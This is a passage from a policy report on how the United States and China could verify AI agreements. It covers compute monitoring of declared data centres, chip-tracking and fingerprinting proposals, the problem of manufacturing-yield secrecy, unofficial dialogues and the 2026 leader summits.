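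The company could use cryptography of the kind Dong describes to prove that a finished model came from the declared training process, without handing over the model. The proof would not show whether the company had trained another model.

The infrastructure approach relies on evidence from physical equipment, which would normally include chips, networks and data centres. It is the closest approach to Western compute proposals and the most likely to reveal an undeclared training run. It is also the most intrusive, because records of chip use could reveal a company's commercial plans or a government's military plans. The abstract names this approach but does not mention chips, data centres or compute.

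Western researchers have sketched six largely independent ways for states to check one another: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on personnel. Combining chip features, monitoring devices and personnel makes cheating harder, since a company that fools the auditors would also have to fool the equipment. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

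Shih and colleagues also caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Their paper is the best evidence in this report that Chinese scholars will put their names to work on infrastructure-based verification if they help design it, though it is not an offer from the Chinese government. The paper came out five days after new American limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres took effect.

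### Monitoring data centres on both sides

No Chinese author discussed here sets out a scheme for the two countries to monitor each other's compute. Western researchers have described most of the parts, which would fit together roughly as follows:

1. Each government declares every data centre above an agreed size, with its location, its power supply and the number and type of its AI chips.
2. The other side checks the declaration with satellite images, electricity records and visits to count the chips.
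3. Monitoring equipment at each site records how the operator uses the chips, without copying models or data.
4. Each side looks for undeclared data centres, using intelligence and records of chip production and sales.
5. The two sides follow an agreed procedure when something does not match.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, proposes a way to carry out the third step. Governments would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres to collect evidence. They would also build one more data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse that evidence with privacy-preserving computations. An inspector might learn, for instance, that a training run stayed within the agreed limit, but not what the model was for.

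The first two steps are easier because outsiders can see a large data centre and its power supply. For this reason, an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, calls monitoring training compute the most straightforward kind of verifiable limit on AI. An agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they used the chips.

The same article uses the 1963 nuclear test ban to warn that an AI agreement could cover the existence of large data centres, which satellites can see, but not the work done inside them. Negotiators of the test ban had wanted to prohibit every test, but they could not agree on the intrusive inspections needed to check for underground explosions, so the treaty left underground tests out.

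How small a data centre could escape notice? *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, puts the size at which outsiders can detect one at about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Suppose a hidden site had slightly fewer than that. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the time needed to reach the EU threshold would be:

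10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

That is about 29 days. The same site would reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. Detection at this scale would therefore catch secret training of the very largest models, but a violator willing to take longer could still train a powerful one.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, which shows that outsiders can detect a site of that size and may be able to detect smaller ones. However, according to the survey, researchers have not studied active concealment enough. A government that knew what outsiders were looking for in satellite images could put the chips in an existing factory, where the power use would attract less attention.

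The four questions from the start, about coverage, data, standards and breaches, separate this scheme clearly from the location checks that Congress is considering.

| Question | Location check imposed by the United States | Mutual monitoring of declared data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Buyers of American chips abroad | Large data centres in both countries, whoever made the chips |
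| Who holds the data or the keys? | American suppliers, BIS or auditors that BIS accepts | Both governments, on the same terms |
| Who wrote the standard? | Congress, the Commerce Department and American companies | Engineers from both countries |
| What follows from a breach? | Loss of licences or supplies, and possibly a disabled chip | Whatever the two sides agree, such as questions followed by a joint visit |

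The two schemes can share much of their technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be ready in about a year. BIS, exporters or accredited auditors would carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald add that the same mechanisms could help monitor future international agreements on AI. The engineering probably allows this, but a Chinese official would first encounter these tools as instruments of American export enforcement. That could make the tools harder to reuse in a treaty, even if different people ran them.

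The last row of the table is the most dangerous one to leave vague. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify what should happen after detection. Some hardware proposals build the response into the chip. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes "offline licensing", under which a chip needs a special licence to operate. The issuer could stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence, without sending a shutdown signal. A Chinese buyer would have the same objection to this as to a kill switch.

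Equal terms would burden the United States and China differently. The United States has far more AI compute, so it would have to open more sites to inspection. China might still lose more by declaring its chips, because Washington would learn from a precise count how well the export controls were working. Chinese officials have long argued in nuclear diplomacy that transparency hurts the weaker side, which relies partly on uncertainty to protect itself. That argument could easily be extended to chips, although none of the Chinese authors discussed here does so.

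American companies could also object, because a cloud provider would have to let Chinese engineers help design equipment that sits beside its most valuable systems. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a verification scheme before technical ones do. The survey does not model how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the hardest part of any agreement between them.

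### Chips made in China

An American location check works only on chips whose supplier cooperates with the American government. Nvidia can require its customers to run tracking software, but not the operators of data centres that use only Huawei chips.

This gap will widen if China uses more of its own hardware. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, says that the Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because the United States could exploit the dependence at any time. They know that Nvidia's chips will be better for training for some time, but prefer that disadvantage to permanent reliance on a foreign supplier. If MacCarthy is right about their reasoning, location checks give Chinese buyers another reason to switch to domestic chips, and Washington would then be able to locate a shrinking share of China's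 compute.

Verifying a treaty would require counting Chinese chips at the factory, which is difficult without the manufacturer's help. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a Chinese plant processes 5,000 silicon wafers a month and fits 60 large AI chips on each. The plant would make 90,000 usable chips a month if 30 percent of them work, and 180,000 if 60 percent do. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers but not the share of working chips could miss 90,000 chips a month, enough for nine clusters of 10,000.

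A chip factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, is among the most closely guarded figures in the industry. In China's case, it would also show how much progress manufacturers have made without the foreign machines that export controls deny them. American officials could use the same figure to check compliance with a treaty and to tighten the controls. China would want firm limits on who saw it, and matching records for American chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

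The gap is serious for any treaty meant to account for nearly all AI chips. A treaty that covered every Nvidia chip and no Huawei chip would leave the United States unable to see part of China's compute while exposing most of its own. A rule that relied on features found only in American chips would be just as bad for China, because it would leave Chinese operators subject to an American company's firmware.

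Even when both sides know where a chip is, they may not believe what it reports. An American inspector has little reason to trust a record signed by a Huawei processor, because Huawei wrote the firmware and holds the keys, and a Chinese inspector has the same problem with Nvidia. Most proposals for monitoring how a chip is used soon face this distrust because they rely on secure areas inside the chip or on components attached to it.

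*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes, as its title suggests, taking fingerprints of everything that goes into and comes out of a cluster. These fingerprints are codes calculated from data, in the same way as a hash. The two sides need not both trust the processors that do the AI work. The fingerprints provide raw evidence of how an operator has used its compute, which inspectors could later use to check whether a declaration was correct and whether the operator had followed the rules.

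The approach suits US-China verification because it should work much the same way on Chinese and American chips. The device that takes the fingerprints still has to be trustworthy, but a simple, single-purpose device is easier for two governments that distrust each other to examine than an AI processor with billions of transistors. Shih and colleagues ask how to conduct "mutually trusted R&D" on verification, and a device like this would be an obvious project. Chinese and American engineers could each take apart a random sample of the devices and compare them with the agreed design.

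Fingerprints do not reveal hidden sites. An operator can connect the device to every cable in a declared data centre and run an undeclared data centre elsewhere. The two governments would still have to compare the number of chips they find in data centres with the number that factories made, which again depends on knowing the yield.

### What the unofficial talks have produced

Track II dialogue has so far concentrated on easier subjects. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an outlet affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, interviewed participants from both countries for *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* ("Picking the low-hanging fruit of China-US AI cooperation"). The article's two "low-hanging fruit" are subjects on which experts already agree: setting up a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and preventing terrorists and others from misusing the most dangerous capabilities.

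Xiao Qian of CISS, who has clearly shown suspicion of American safety language elsewhere, confirmed to the outlet that both serve China's interests. Several policy researchers at American AI safety organisations also supported them. The founders of AI Safety Connect, which works with the United Nations, were already discussing with Chinese and American colleagues how laboratories in the two countries might report incidents to each other while coordinating with their governments.

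Neither subject needs much verification. A government that warns its rival about an incident usually has reason to tell the truth, and nobody would have to count its chips even if it gave no warning. This helps explain why experts could agree on a channel before agreeing on any limit to training. Earlier dialogues went further on some points, and some Chinese scientists have supported registering powerful models with the authorities.

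Yuyuan Tantian also describes misunderstandings that would make a verification agreement harder to write. Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western safety groups in the San Francisco area, considers it a basic problem that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". China and the United States also classify risks differently. A Chinese standards committee separates risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application and risks that follow from its use. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses seven groups, including discrimination, misuse and economic harm.

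American participants repeatedly asked whether Chinese companies, experts and the public worry about losing control of AI. According to Yuyuan Tantian, Americans care most about catastrophe, while the Chinese side cares about specific risks in practical use. This overstates the contrast, since the Shanghai framework includes red lines for loss of control, but it is the account of the talks that readers of Chinese state media get. The difference also matters for verification, because inspectors cannot check a promise to prevent "major risks" if the two governments mean different things by the phrase.

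Like Dong, the outlet mainly wants China to help write global AI standards. It argues that if Americans lead the work without Chinese participation, few other countries will accept the rules or be able to put them into practice. It notes that the Western AI safety community includes few Chinese researchers, although it constantly discusses China. This is the simplest form of the conditional reading, and a government can meet part of the condition with little effort by inviting Chinese engineers before it finishes a standard.

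China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University on 10 March 2026 to compare how the United States and China regulate frontier AI. Officials can let academics compare laws because doing so doesn't require either side to reveal how a model works.

Policy and corporate documents from the two countries give a similarly mixed picture. Researchers compared more than 40 of them in their original languages, using an adapted version of a governance archive called AGORA, to look for similar views of the risks and similar approaches to governing them. They found strong or moderate overlap on several points, including concern about the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of systems and the need to involve many groups in decisions. Agreement on such broad principles is a useful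 start, but it does not ensure that either government would admit the other's inspectors.

Technical work on verification may be a better test of their willingness. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of joint research would be least likely to advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They judged verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be among the most suitable. Siddiqui and a co-author, Sören Mindermann, later worked on the November 2026 paper, so the two papers are not fully independent. The reasoning is still sound, because an engineer can help test a tamper-proof box without learning how to build a better model.

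An essay published in July by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with something less ambitious, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer without a binding agreement. It says mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Work in parallel needs no inspectors and could start at once, but it doesn't solve Dong's problem, because neither country could tell whether the other was doing what it said.

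Going beyond parallel work would be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware, military uses and talent makes any AI safety talks vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security. China would also need an organisation able to take part in verification, and an American negotiator would want to know who could order a Chinese company to open its records. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models, but developers take part voluntarily.

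### The government talks of 2026

The precedent for official dialogue is weak. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI, as their leaders had agreed the previous November. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the meeting made no meaningful progress, and that foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. In Lima later that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks had no second round.

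Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again. The first session was in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. CCTV News reports that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led it. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two sides mainly set out their attitudes and concerns and left specific issues for November.

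Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The governments will establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The quoted passages do not mention chips, data centres or computing power.

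Accounts differ on whether the channel is operating yet. According to a programme that CCTV broadcast in early October, Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said it already was. In November, however, Bessent said the two governments were still setting it up. According to Sputnik, he said that the dialogue should protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

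Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

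Neither promise has a published means of verification. "Minimum guardrails" can't be checked until someone defines the guardrails. The military commitment is clearer, but according to the Oxford report, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A drone's software can change in minutes, and no army wants a rival to inspect it. Monitoring a large data centre would be much easier than verifying a promise about how soldiers make decisions.

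There is no clear public evidence that the governments discussed monitoring compute. Officials may have raised it in private, but none of the announced results concerns training thresholds, declared data centres or the location of chips. Chips came up as a trade dispute. The United States had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disagreements that remained.

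The leaders also differed on how widely any rules should apply. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral arrangement to monitor data centres could in principle satisfy both positions, but each leader would have to accept the other country's checks on his own country's companies.

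The choice of negotiators could help or hinder such an arrangement. Because He and Bessent handle both AI safety and trade, they could offer access to chips in return for inspections, which specialists in a separate safety dialogue would have no authority to do. But combining the two subjects also makes it harder to keep safety measures apart from export controls. ChinaFile reports that some American critics expect Beijing to use the AI talks mainly to complain about those controls. Chinese negotiators have equal reason to wonder whether a request to inspect a data centre is meant to check for dangerous models or to find out how many Nvidia chips are inside.
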